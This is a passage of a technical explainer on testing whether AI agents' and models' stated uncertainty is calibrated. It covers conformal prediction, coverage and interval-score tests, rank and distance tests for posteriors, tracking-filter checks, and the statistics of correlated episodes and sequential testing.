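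The other remedy is to randomise, by building the usual set and then dropping the last state added just often enough to bring coverage down to the chosen level. At a belief of 0.85, the evaluator drops the less likely door two times in three, which gives a coverage of 0.85 + 0.15/3 = 0.90. At 0.97, the set contains only one door, which the evaluator drops about 7% of the time, leaving the set empty. According to *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020), these are the smallest randomised sets with the right coverage. But an empty set doesn't help in choosing a door, and the random dropping adds noise, so the first remedy is usually better.

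### Counting hits

If each of n independent sets covers the truth with probability c, the chance of exactly h hits is

P(h) = [n! / (h! (n − h)!)] · cʰ · (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ʰ

For 20 sets at the 90% level, the one-sided 5% test is the same as for 20 beliefs of 0.9. It rejects the agent's sets if 15 or fewer contain the true value.

An agent whose true coverage is 75% averages 15 hits in 20 sets, but it will score 16 or more, and so pass, about 41% of the time. With 50 sets, the test rejects at 40 hits or fewer, and this agent passes 16% of the time. With 100 sets, the test rejects at 84 hits or fewer, and the agent passes about 1% of the time. The previous section gives the general power calculation.

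The formula applies only when every set has the same total probability, c. If the total probabilities differ, the evaluator can instead simulate a calibrated agent by randomly counting each set as a hit with probability equal to that set's total probability.

A report should also give an interval around the observed coverage, and the choice of method matters in small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on yes-or-no data. With 15 outcomes, Wilson intervals contained the true rate 96% of the time and ordinary bootstrap intervals only 69%. One reason is that if all 15 sets contain their true values, so does every set in every resample, and the bootstrap interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

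### Charging for width

An agent can pass any one-sided coverage test by giving enormous intervals. The *interval score*, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u at level 1 − α,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside)

The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty of 2/α for each unit of distance between the truth and the interval when the truth falls outside, and lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so the penalty is 40 per unit. Suppose the agent moves the lower end down by a tiny amount. This always adds that amount to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 40 times as much whenever the truth lies below the interval. The move lowers the expected score if the agent thinks the truth has more than a one in 40 chance, or 2.5%, of lying below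 the interval. The best lower end is therefore the 2.5th percentile of the agent's belief, and by the same argument the best upper end is the 97.5th. The interval score is proper because the agent minimizes its expected score by reporting these percentiles.

Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, use this score to test agents that measure the thermal properties of a material. They apply it to base-10 logarithms, so an error by a given factor gets the same penalty at every scale. In their example, the true conductivity is 0.70.

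| Reported 95% range | Charge for width | Charge for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68–0.72 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.35–1.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.80–1.75 | 0.34 | 2.32 | 2.66 |
| 1.15–1.25 | 0.04 | 8.62 | 8.66 |

A coverage test treats the first two ranges as equally good and the last two as equally bad.

### FermiEval

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, October 2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of rough estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies). The model gives two whole-number exponents and states that the correct exponent lies between them with 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% probability. There are 500 questions for fitting corrections and 500 for testing.

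In the main results, the 99% intervals from three small commercial models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model) contained the truth only 65% of the time on average. Whole-number exponents cannot explain this shortfall, because rounding to whole states makes intervals from correct beliefs contain the truth more often than the stated level.

Raising the requested confidence level barely changed coverage. GPT-4o mini's intervals covered 63% of answers at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of its full belief on each question and builds its interval as if that part were the whole. Coverage would then level off at the share of the full belief that this part contains. These results fit the theory, but they would fit equally well if the percentage in the prompt had little influence on the model's answers.

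GPT-4o mini's token probabilities implied a wider range of belief than its answers did. For each level, Epstein and colleagues built a set by adding possible exponents from most to least probable, then used the range the set spanned as the interval. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. But at the 90% level the interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3, because the extra width raised the score more than the avoided misses lowered it.

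They also corrected the intervals by *conformal prediction*, which uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the intervals need to be:

1. For each known question, measure how far the truth fell outside the interval. If it fell inside, record its distance from the nearer end as a negative number.
2. Sort these n distances from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
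3. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that distance.

With 19 known questions and a 90% target, the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is the second-largest distance. If that distance is three powers of ten, every new interval extends by three powers of ten at each end. On FermiEval, the corrected intervals had almost exactly the stated coverage. The average interval score fell by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level, from 293 to 119. It fell even though the intervals were much wider, because the added width raised the score by far less than the prevented misses lowered it.

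### Results from newer models

FermiEval used small models from 2024 and 2025. Several studies from 2026 tested newer ones on other kinds of question.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave eleven models a news search tool and 1,000 questions about quantities that became known after the models' training data ended. *Predictive Credit* (2026) tested forecasts of machine-learning results. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) had six models predict the results of economics studies from the studies' published plans.

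Weston and colleagues tested agents that had to gather their own evidence. Each agent could run four heating experiments on a simulated sample and fit a supplied simulator to the data. In some tasks, the simulator lacked a physical effect that the sample had, such as a glued joint.

| Study | Stated level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9–44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5–79.1% |
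| *Predictive Credit* | 80% | 46–54% |
| Vivalt | 80% | 65.3% for GPT-5.1, 74.7–82.9% for five other models |
| Weston and colleagues, tasks with missing physics | 95% | 20–62% for seven models, 94% for GPT-6 Astra, 99% for Claude Fable 5.2 |

Overconfidence is still common but no longer universal. The models Vivalt tested also gave wider intervals for results that were harder to predict. Her evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests, because the 862 to 1,459 questions came from only 21 to 36 papers. She could reject 80% coverage only for GPT-5.1, but coverage for some of the other models could still differ from 80% by several percentage points.

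The two successful models in Weston and colleagues' study succeeded without being vague. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, and Astra's ranges were no wider than Opus's. Astra often heated the sample gently, which made the missing effects too small to matter, and it based its answer on data that the simulator could fit. Opus usually combined data that the simulator could not fit.

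Advice to widen their ranges changed nothing for the three Claude 5.5 models that received it. Advice to copy Astra's method improved their interval scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, but coverage rose by at most 7 percentage points. Their estimates moved closer to the true values, but their ranges also narrowed, so the true values still often fell outside them. The interval score alone would not have shown how little coverage improved.

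More reasoning helps in some cases. In the heating tasks, Opus 5.5's coverage rose from 62% at its default reasoning setting to 97% at its second-highest, while it wrote about 13 times as much. But Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning, and the older and open-weight models that Weston and colleagues tried at higher settings showed no detectable improvement in their interval scores.

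### Average coverage and coverage in each kind of situation

All these figures are averages, and average coverage can match the stated level even when no group's coverage does. For example, if an agent's 90% sets contain the truth in 100% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, and the two kinds of case are equally common, average coverage is 90%. *Conditional coverage* is the stricter requirement that the sets reach the stated level within each kind of situation.

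Average coverage can hide failures in particular cases. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) shows this for TimesFM-3, a Google model that forecasts time series. Averaged over nine kinds of simulated series, its 80% intervals covered between 80% and 83% of outcomes at every series length, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%. In the heating tasks, current Claude models covered the truth nearly every time when the right physics was available, so averaging over all tasks would also have made their failures look much milder.

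The groups must depend only on what the agent could have known when it stated the interval, as in Dawid's rule for calibration tests. Qin and Andriushchenko report that coverage was above 80% for most models when the true answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was above 100,000. They conclude that models handle large quantities badly. This may be true, but the comparison groups questions by their true answers, and even a calibrated forecaster will miss more often among answers that turned out surprisingly large. Their comparison by number of searches avoids this problem. Coverage fell from about 86% when the agent searched once to 65% when it searched five times, and the agent could have widened its intervals accordingly because it knew how often it had searched.

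The rule fails when cases are grouped by the true hidden state. Suppose a rare infection is always the least likely diagnosis, and the evidence never justifies giving it a probability above 4%. A doctor with correct beliefs can leave it out of every 95% set. These sets contain the true diagnosis for at least 96% of patients, but for none of those who have the infection. The doctor's beliefs are still correct, but the sets would be a poor basis for deciding whom to test. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to guarantee coverage for each true state by running the conformal correction separately on past cases of each disease. This requires enough past cases of the rare infection.

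### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal correction guarantees average coverage between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where 1 − α is the target and n is the number of known cases (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*). The guarantee requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the known ones, meaning that their order carries no information. With 500 known questions and a 99% target, average coverage is between 99% and 99.2%. The upper limit also assumes no ties among the distances, but whole-number exponents produce many ties.

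The guarantee applies to the corrected set, whatever the quality of the belief behind it. If a model answered every FermiEval question with "exactly 10⁵", the correction would widen this to the same huge range for every question, and that range would cover 99% of new answers. The coverage would come entirely from the known answers. Qin and Andriushchenko make a similar point when they test models' own intervals rather than corrected ones. To learn about an agent's belief, an evaluator needs to measure coverage before correction, and can also report how much the correction widened the set.

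Correcting the set does not help an agent that acts on its original belief. Even an agent that receives the corrected set does not have the probabilities of the states in it. In the Tiger problem, a set containing both doors is consistent with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.85 that the tiger is behind a given door, and the agent needs that probability to choose an action.

The guarantee can also fail when the agent changes its behaviour, because the new cases differ from the old ones. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested this with a model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will show after each movement. They resampled 192 recorded movements so that small ones were common in the calibration data and large ones were common afterwards. The prediction model stayed the same, but its errors were larger for large movements, so coverage of the 90% sets fell to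 55%.

Giving more weight to the calibration cases that resembled the new movements brought coverage back to 91%. Mittal and Gupta could estimate the weights from the movements, without seeing any new outcomes. The method works only if the calibration data include some movements of every kind the robot will make and each movement still has the same effects. Under the strongest shift, the weighting also reduced the effective sample size from 500 calibration cases to about 73.

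## Rank and distance tests for continuous hidden states

A coverage test checks intervals at one chosen level. If the hidden state is a number, such as a position or an unknown parameter, an evaluator can check every level at once by recording where the true value falls in the belief distribution.

*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a simulated ball throw. The hidden state is the angle of the throw, and the observation is the measured distance the ball travels, which also depends on wind and measurement error. A ball that lands 13 metres away may have been thrown at a low angle or a high one, but probably not at one in between, so the correct belief about the angle has two peaks.

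### Ranking the truth among samples

Suppose the belief gives a total probability of 0.30 to angles below the true one. That number is the *probability integral transform* (PIT) of the true angle:

u = F(θ*)

Here θ* is the true state, and F(t) is the probability that the belief assigns to values up to t. If the belief is the exact posterior, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, u is at most 0.30 exactly when the truth lies in the lowest 30% of the belief, which happens 30% of the time under the exact posterior, and the same reasoning applies to any other percentage. The central 90% interval contains the truth whenever u is between 0.05 and 0.95, so if u is evenly spread, central intervals have the right coverage at every level.

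Many methods supply a belief only as a collection of samples. *Simulation-based calibration* (SBC) handles these by replacing u with a rank:

1. Draw a true state from the prior, which is the distribution of states before any observation.
2. Run the simulator with that state to produce observations.
3. Work out the belief from the observations, and draw L samples from it.
4. Count how many samples lie below the true state. This count is the rank, from 0 to L.
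5. Repeat with new true states and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the samples come from the exact posterior, the truth and the L samples are L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. The truth is then equally likely to have any of the L + 1 ranks, so the histogram of ranks is flat apart from chance variation. With 99 samples there are 100 possible ranks, which divide evenly into ten bins.

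A flat histogram is evidence of calibration only for simulated data. Deistler and colleagues warn that neural networks trained on simulations can behave erratically when a real observation falls outside the range of what the simulator produces, such as a throw carried by an unusually strong gust. The network may then return a confident but meaningless belief rather than the very uncertain one we would want.

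### Reading the histogram

The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong with the belief. In the table, the exact posterior is a bell curve, and each faulty belief is a bell curve with the wrong width or centre.

| Belief | Shape | Lowest tenth of ranks | Middle fifth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | Flat | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Half the correct standard deviation | U-shaped | 26% | 10% | 26% |
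| Twice the correct standard deviation | Humped | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Centre too high by half a standard deviation | Slopes down to the right | 22% | 18% | 4% |

When a belief is too narrow, the truth often lies above or below nearly all its samples, which produces the U. A belief that is too wide has samples on both sides of the truth. The slope is easy to read backwards. A belief that is too high makes the left side of the histogram taller, because most samples lie above the truth and give it a low rank.

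A U shape can come from beliefs that are centred in the wrong place as well as from beliefs that are too narrow. Suppose every belief has the correct width, but half are centred one standard deviation too high and half one standard deviation too low. The lowest and highest tenths then each hold 20% of the ranks. Widening the beliefs would flatten the histogram without correcting their centres. If the evaluator can tell the two groups apart from the observations, separate histograms will slope in opposite directions, showing that one group is centred too high and the other too low.

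Small errors take many simulations to detect. With 200 ranks, correct beliefs put about 40 in the two outer tenths combined, give or take 6. Beliefs that are 10% too narrow put about 50 there, which chance could also produce. Each rank also requires a new belief. A network may produce one in milliseconds, but an agent may have to play a whole game to supply one rank.

### Distances to a reference point

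Ranking requires ordered values, so we have to test a belief about several quantities one quantity at a time. Suppose a robot is in either the north-east or the south-west corner of a square room, with equal probability, but its belief gives 25% to a small patch in each of the four corners. The belief correctly gives the robot an even chance of being in the east and an even chance of being in the north. Both rank histograms are therefore flat, even though the belief puts half its probability on corners where the robot never is.

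TARP, short for Tests of Accuracy with Random Points, measures distances instead. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, give this procedure:

1. Draw a true state, simulate observations and draw samples from the belief, as in SBC.
2. Choose a reference point r at random in the space of possible states.
3. Compute f, the fraction of samples that lie closer to r than the true state does.
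4. Repeat many times. For each level c between 0 and 1, the coverage is the fraction of cases in which f is below c.

For the exact posterior, the coverage at every level c equals c, so a histogram of f is flat. The method needs only samples and a distance measure. Lemos and colleagues first rescale every coordinate to run from 0 to 1, so that coordinates with large numerical ranges don't dominate the distance.

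With the reference point in the north-east corner, the truth falls in the nearest quarter of the robot's belief 50% of the time and in the farthest quarter the other 50%, though each should contain it 25% of the time. With the reference point in the north-west corner, the truth always falls in the middle half of the distances. If the evaluator scatters reference points evenly over the room and pools the results, these two patterns cancel exactly and the histogram is flat, so it is worth repeating the test with the reference point fixed in different places.

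Distance tests can also detect faults that rank tests miss in beliefs about a single quantity. Lemos and colleagues drew true values between −5 and 5 and shifted each belief towards 2.5 if the true value was positive, or towards −2.5 if it was negative. They chose the size of the shift so that the most-probable-first credible sets would have perfect coverage. The rank histogram is also flat, because the relative rank rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the true value goes from 0 to 5, and falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the true value goes from 0 to −5.

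TARP detected the shift. When the truth is near either end of the range, most reference points and nearly all of the misplaced belief lie on the inner side of it. The samples are then closer to the reference point than the truth is, so f is near 1. In one dimension, about 14.5% of the values of f fall in the highest tenth and 5.5% in the lowest.

The test also works with many hidden quantities at once. In a simplified astronomy problem, Lemos and colleagues estimated the brightness of 256 pixels in a galaxy's undistorted image from a distorted one. They used 500 simulations with 1,000 samples each. The exact sampling method passed, and one they knew to be slightly biased failed.

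### A belief that ignores all observations

A belief that always equals the prior, whatever the observations, passes the rank test. The simulator draws the true state from the prior, and the L samples also come from the prior, independently of the true state. The true state and the samples are therefore L + 1 independent draws from one distribution, so every rank has probability 1/(L + 1) and the histogram is flat.

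An agent that always reports the prior is the continuous version of the Tiger problem agent that always says 0.5, which is calibrated but has no resolution. Lemos and colleagues prove that reporting the prior also gives correct coverage for credible sets built by adding the most probable states first. Because the belief never changes, its 90% set never changes either, and a true state drawn from the prior falls inside that set 90% of the time.

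A belief that uses only part of the evidence can also pass the rank test, so the test cannot show whether an agent has used everything it observed. For example, an agent might forget everything except its latest observation and apply Bayes' rule correctly to that one. Among all cases with the same latest observation, the truth and the samples still follow the same distribution, so the ranks are uniform.

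TARP has the same weakness if the reference points do not depend on the observations. Lemos and colleagues demonstrated this with a hidden number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, observed through 50 readings that each had noise of standard deviation 0.1. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the prior is about 70 times too wide as an estimate of it. The prior still passed the test when the reference points were drawn at random between 0 and 1.

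The prior failed when each reference point was instead the first reading plus a random amount between 0 and 1. The reference point then tends to be near the truth, because both are near the reading, but it does not tend to be near samples from the prior.

The failure is easy to calculate if the reference point is placed exactly on the first reading. The reading is within 0.2 of the truth about 95% of the time. The prior never puts more than about 16% of its probability within 0.2 of any point, so f is below 0.16 in at least 95% of cases, when it should be below 0.16 in only 16%. The exact posterior still passes because, once the observations are known, the reference point is fixed and the truth and the samples are draws from the same distribution.

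Lemos and colleagues also prove that if the coverage is right at every level, for every rule for choosing the reference point from the observations, then the belief must be the exact posterior, assuming both vary continuously. Nobody can try every rule, so the evaluator has to guess what the agent might be ignoring and choose a rule that uses it. For example, to test whether an agent that tracks a moving object remembers an earlier sighting, the evaluator would place the reference point where that sighting occurred.

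### When the true value stays fixed

SBC and TARP average over many true states. A scientist who wants to measure one constant of nature has a single true value, and the beliefs could be poor at that value even if they are right on average. *Coverage is not enough* (Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier, 2026) studied this problem in cosmology. Its hidden parameter describes how far the density variations of the early universe departed from a bell curve.

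They trained a neural network on 800 simulated universes, with the parameter between −300 and 300, and tuned it using SBC and TARP. They then applied it to 1,000 new simulations in which the parameter was 0. For comparison, they ran a conventional analysis that assumes bell-curve noise. Both methods used summaries of how matter clusters: the power spectrum (which compares pairs of points), the bispectrum (which compares triples), and a set of wavelet measurements.

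| Data | Network, 68% intervals | Network, 95% intervals | Conventional, 68% intervals | Conventional, 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | 58% | 93% | 71% | 97% |
| Bispectrum | 60% | 95% | 72% | 99% |
| Power spectrum and bispectrum | 62% | 96% | 71% | 97% |
| Wavelets | 59% | 91% | 70% | 97% |
| All three | 60% | 91% | 73% | 98% |

The network's 68% intervals covered the true value too rarely with every kind of data, by more than chance would explain. This does not prove that its beliefs were wrong, because even an exact posterior can have the wrong coverage at a fixed true value, as with the rare infection in the previous section. Suppose a hidden number comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent gets one reading with a noise of 1. The exact 68% interval covers the truth 68% of the time on average over numbers drawn from that curve,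 but 84% of the time when the truth is 0 and only 28% of the time when it is 2.

Alokda and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figures to compare the two methods. The comparison is most reliable for the power spectrum, the only one of these data sets that passed all six of their tests of the bell-curve assumption. For that data set, the two methods' best estimates nearly always agreed (a rank correlation of 0.97), but their estimates of uncertainty often differed (0.48).

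Combining the power spectrum with the bispectrum gave a clearer sign of trouble. More data should usually make a belief narrower. In the conventional analysis, the combined belief was at least as narrow as both separate beliefs in 84.3% of simulations. For the network, this happened in only 6.7%. A version of the network tuned to minimise its training loss, rather than to pass the calibration tests, reached 19.8%.

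The network apparently lost information when it received both kinds of data. This is a milder form of returning the prior, and calibration tests can miss it for the reason given in the proof above. The tests may also have had too little power to detect it, since only 200 simulations with varying true values were left over from training. An evaluator can run the same check on an agent by giving it part of the evidence, then all of it, and seeing whether its beliefs become more accurate on average.

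### Tests for tracking filters

Engineers who track vehicles and aircraft usually describe a belief by a best estimate x̂ and a covariance matrix P, which gives the stated variance of each error and how the errors vary together. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (Walsh, 2024) simulates a typical case, in which an object moves across a plane and the state has four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity. The sensor measures only position, so the tracking program, or filter, has to infer the velocity.

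The *normalized estimation error squared* (NEES) compares the actual error with the stated uncertainty:

NEES = (x̂ − x)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x̂ − x)

where x is the true state. In one dimension this is just the squared error divided by the stated variance. With several dimensions and uncorrelated errors, it is the sum of those ratios. If the four errors are 2, 1, 1 and 0 times their stated standard deviations, NEES is 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6.

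If the errors follow the Gaussian distribution that the filter reports, NEES has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension, so its average is 4 for a four-dimensional state. A single value of 6 is weak evidence of a faulty filter, because a correct filter gives 6 or more about 20% of the time. Engineers therefore average NEES over many independent runs.

For 20 runs, the sum has a chi-squared distribution with 20 × 4 = 80 degrees of freedom, which lies between 57.2 and 106.6 with 95% probability. Dividing by 20 gives an acceptance range for the average of 2.9 to 5.3. A higher average means the filter's errors are larger than its stated uncertainty implies, and a lower one means they are smaller. If all the stated standard deviations are 20% too small, the average NEES should be 6.25, and a test with 20 runs will detect the problem about four times in five.

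Because NEES squares the errors, a few outliers can dominate it. One error of six standard deviations adds 36 to the sum, or 1.8 to the average over 20 runs, so it helps to look at the individual values as well. Averages can also hide errors that cancel. Forsling, Julier and Hendeby (2024), in *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications*, give an example with two dimensions:

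| | Variance of error 1 | Variance of error 2 | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the filter | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Actual | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The average NEES is 2, the correct value, but the filter leaves out the correlation between the two errors. The true variance is 25% larger than stated for one combination of the errors and 25% smaller for another. Forsling and colleagues propose keeping the whole matrix of normalized errors and testing its largest and smallest eigenvalues. With enough data, these would be 1.25 and 0.75 here, when both should be 1. A filter that always returns a bell-curve prior also has the right average NEES, for the same reason that it passes the rank test.

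NEES requires the true state, whereas the *normalized innovation squared* (NIS) needs only the observations. Before each measurement, the filter predicts what the sensor will report. The innovation ỹ is the actual measurement minus the prediction, and S is the covariance that the filter expects it to have:

NIS = ỹᵀ S⁻¹ ỹ

For a correct filter, the average normalized innovation squared (NIS) equals the number of quantities in each measurement. An engineer can compute this average over successive time steps during normal operation.

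### The drone that was not where the tracker put it

Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel (2026), in *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*, computed both measures for a simulated drone tracker. A mobile-phone base station receives a phone's signal after it bounces off the drone. It measures the length of the signal's path, how fast that length is changing and the direction of the echo. The filter uses these three quantities to estimate the drone's horizontal position and velocity, which form a four-dimensional state.

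NIS averaged 0.55, well below the expected 3, which suggests that the filter was too cautious. But NEES averaged 23.29 against an expected 4, so the actual squared errors were nearly six times as large as the filter predicted. That average is far above the acceptance range of 1.9 to 6.8, which is calculated by counting each of the five runs as only one independent error. All five runs followed the same flight path and differed only in the random noise, so the average may not apply to other paths.

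This is largely because the measured path length was consistently about 8 metres too short, and the measurements varied around that wrong value by only 2.3 metres. The filter assumed that the errors had no consistent direction and a standard deviation of 8 metres, so repeated agreement between measurements counted as evidence that its estimate was accurate.

A one-dimensional example shows why this affects the two measures so differently. Suppose a sensor with the same bias and scatter measures the distance to a stationary object 16 times. A filter that assumes independent errors with a standard deviation of 8 metres, and starts with no useful prior information, will report a standard deviation of 8/√16 = 2 metres for its estimate. The estimate is still about 8 metres too short, so NEES is about 8²/2² = 16, when it should average 1.

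The next measurement will also be about 8 metres too short, and so will the filter's prediction of it. The bias therefore cancels out of the innovation, which is the difference between the two, but remains in the estimate. The two typically differ by only 2.4 metres, while the filter predicts a typical difference of about 8.2 metres. NIS is therefore about 0.08, when it should also average 1.

The drone filter also had a structural fault, because it assumed a fixed height and a constant velocity. Gurung and colleagues conclude that such a model could not represent the geometry well enough for its uncertainty estimates to be accurate.

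An engineer who had only NIS would probably have made the filter worse. An NIS of 0.55 suggests that the assumed measurement noise is too large. Reducing it would bring NIS closer to 3 but make the filter more confident, pushing NEES even further above 4. Raising it would lower both measures, so no noise setting could correct both.

Agreement between whole runs can be just as misleading. Gurung and colleagues later gave the base station a wider antenna so that the filter could estimate the drone's height. The true height was 55 metres, but the five runs ended with estimates between 48.9 and 49.3 metres. With the original antenna and a second phone in a different place, the estimate was 55.3 metres.

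## Pooling beliefs from the same episode

An agent that states a belief at every step can produce hundreds of scored beliefs from a few dozen games. These beliefs are not independent observations, because beliefs about the same hidden state tend to be wrong together. This happens even when the agent's beliefs are exact. In the Tiger problem, the tiger doesn't move between the first two sounds. If an agent with exact beliefs states one after each sound, the two errors (outcome minus stated probability) have a correlation of 0.82.

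The correlation disappears if the agent learns each outcome before it states the next belief and uses that information correctly. A weather forecaster gets this feedback every day, but most agents get none until the episode ends. An agent may also misjudge how its opponent plays for a whole game, and every belief that relies on that assumption will be off in the same direction.

### Effective sample size

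A standard formula from survey sampling estimates how many independent observations the beliefs are worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of beliefs, m is the number per episode and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same episode. With 40 episodes of 20 steps there are 800 beliefs. If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 800 beliefs carry about as much information as 76 independent ones. The table also gives the margin of error for the observed frequency, assuming the agent is calibrated and always assigns a probability of 0.8.

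| Correlation within an episode | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | ±2.8 points |
| 0.1 | 276 | ±4.7 points |
| 0.5 | 76 | ±9.0 points |
| 1 | 40 | ±12.4 points |

Longer episodes barely increase the effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.5, doubling their length to 40 steps raises it only from 76 to 78, and no length can raise it above 80. Doubling the number of episodes instead raises it to 152.

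*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using the formula's result in an exact binomial calculation gives only an approximation. The formula also describes an average over all the beliefs, so a single bin may be less affected. If each of the 40 episodes contributes two beliefs to a bin, those 80 beliefs provide about as much information as 53 independent ones.

### Resampling whole episodes

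Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap that keeps each episode intact:

1. Draw 40 episodes at random from the 40, with replacement, and keep every belief in each one drawn.
2. Compute the calibration measure.
3. Repeat this, say, 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples in this way. For an average error, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that does the same job:

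SE = (1/n) · √( Σ꜀ (Σᵢ (eᵢ꜀ − ē))² )

The inner sum adds the errors in episode c, each measured from the overall average ē, before squaring. If 20 errors in an episode are all equal, the square of their sum is 20 times the sum of their squares, so the episode counts as one observation. Unrelated errors mostly cancel in the sum.

Both methods need enough episodes. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small, so 40 episodes is slightly too few. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly had correct coverage at every sample size. Resampling episodes does not correct the small-sample bias of ECE.

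Episodes may also be related. If an agent plays each of 50 games four times, runs of the same game share its difficulty, so the researcher should resample games rather than individual runs. The test that simulates a calibrated agent must also change, because it draws a separate outcome for every belief, even those from the same episode. The simplest fix is to test one belief from each episode, at a step chosen in advance.

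### Looking at results as they arrive

Standard tests assume that the researcher sets the number of episodes beforehand. In practice, people check the results every week and stop when something seems wrong, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a fixed-sample test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model never changes. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated common tests of whether one forecaster is better than another. When the decision to stop depended on the data, tests at the 5% level rejected the null hypothesis up to 15% of the time.

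*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) avoids this with *e-values*, which can be thought of as a gambler's winnings from betting against the agent. Suppose the agent gives an event a probability of 0.9 once per episode, and a researcher suspects that the true frequency is 0.8. The researcher starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 whenever the event happens, and doubles it (0.2/0.1) whenever it does not. If 0.9 is correct, the average factor is 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the bet makes no money on average. The researcher rejects calibration once the stake reaches 1/0.05 = 20. For a calibrated agent, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the researcher checks, by a general rule that *CELEUS* (2026) also uses.

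If the true frequency is 0.8, the stake reaches 20 after a little over 70 episodes on average. If it is 0.88, the stake tends to shrink over time and will most likely never reach 20. The researcher may adjust the bet between episodes using the results so far. Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that e-values generally have less power than ordinary tests.

The researcher must also settle each bet before placing the next. Suppose an agent says at each of 20 steps that it has a 0.9 chance of finishing its task, and it fails. If each bet doubles the stake when the agent fails, the 20 bets together multiply it by about a million, even though a calibrated agent fails one such episode in ten. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) deals with the same problem in forecasts made several periods ahead, either by changing the stopping rule or by redefining the bets. For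 an agent, the researcher can average the 20 factors by which the bets multiply the stake. This makes a single bet per episode, so the failure doubles the stake only once.

### Steps and whole runs

Correlation also means that calibrated confidence in each step doesn't determine how often the whole run succeeds. Suppose a calibrated agent states 95% confidence in each of 20 steps and needs every step to succeed. If the steps are independent, the run succeeds 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. If they all succeed or fail together, it succeeds 95% of the time. If exactly one step fails in each run, and is equally likely to be any of the 20, the run never succeeds, even though each step still succeeds 95% of the time.

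Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.95 and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.926, compared with 0.903 if they were independent. With more than two steps, the correlations between pairs don't determine the probability that all of them succeed. That probability is always the product of each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded.

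Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A built-in planner computes how far the agent is from its goal, and they counted a step as correct if it did not increase that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would be free of errors, but 62% were. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

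Overconfidence about individual steps can matter much more than correlation between them. In another experiment, a model answered chains of four mathematics problems within one conversation. The product of its stated confidences averaged 84%, the product of its actual success rates was 37%, and the model got all four problems right in 42% of chains. Overconfidence accounts for the 47-point gap between 84% and 37%, and correlation accounts for the 5-point gap between 37% and 42%.

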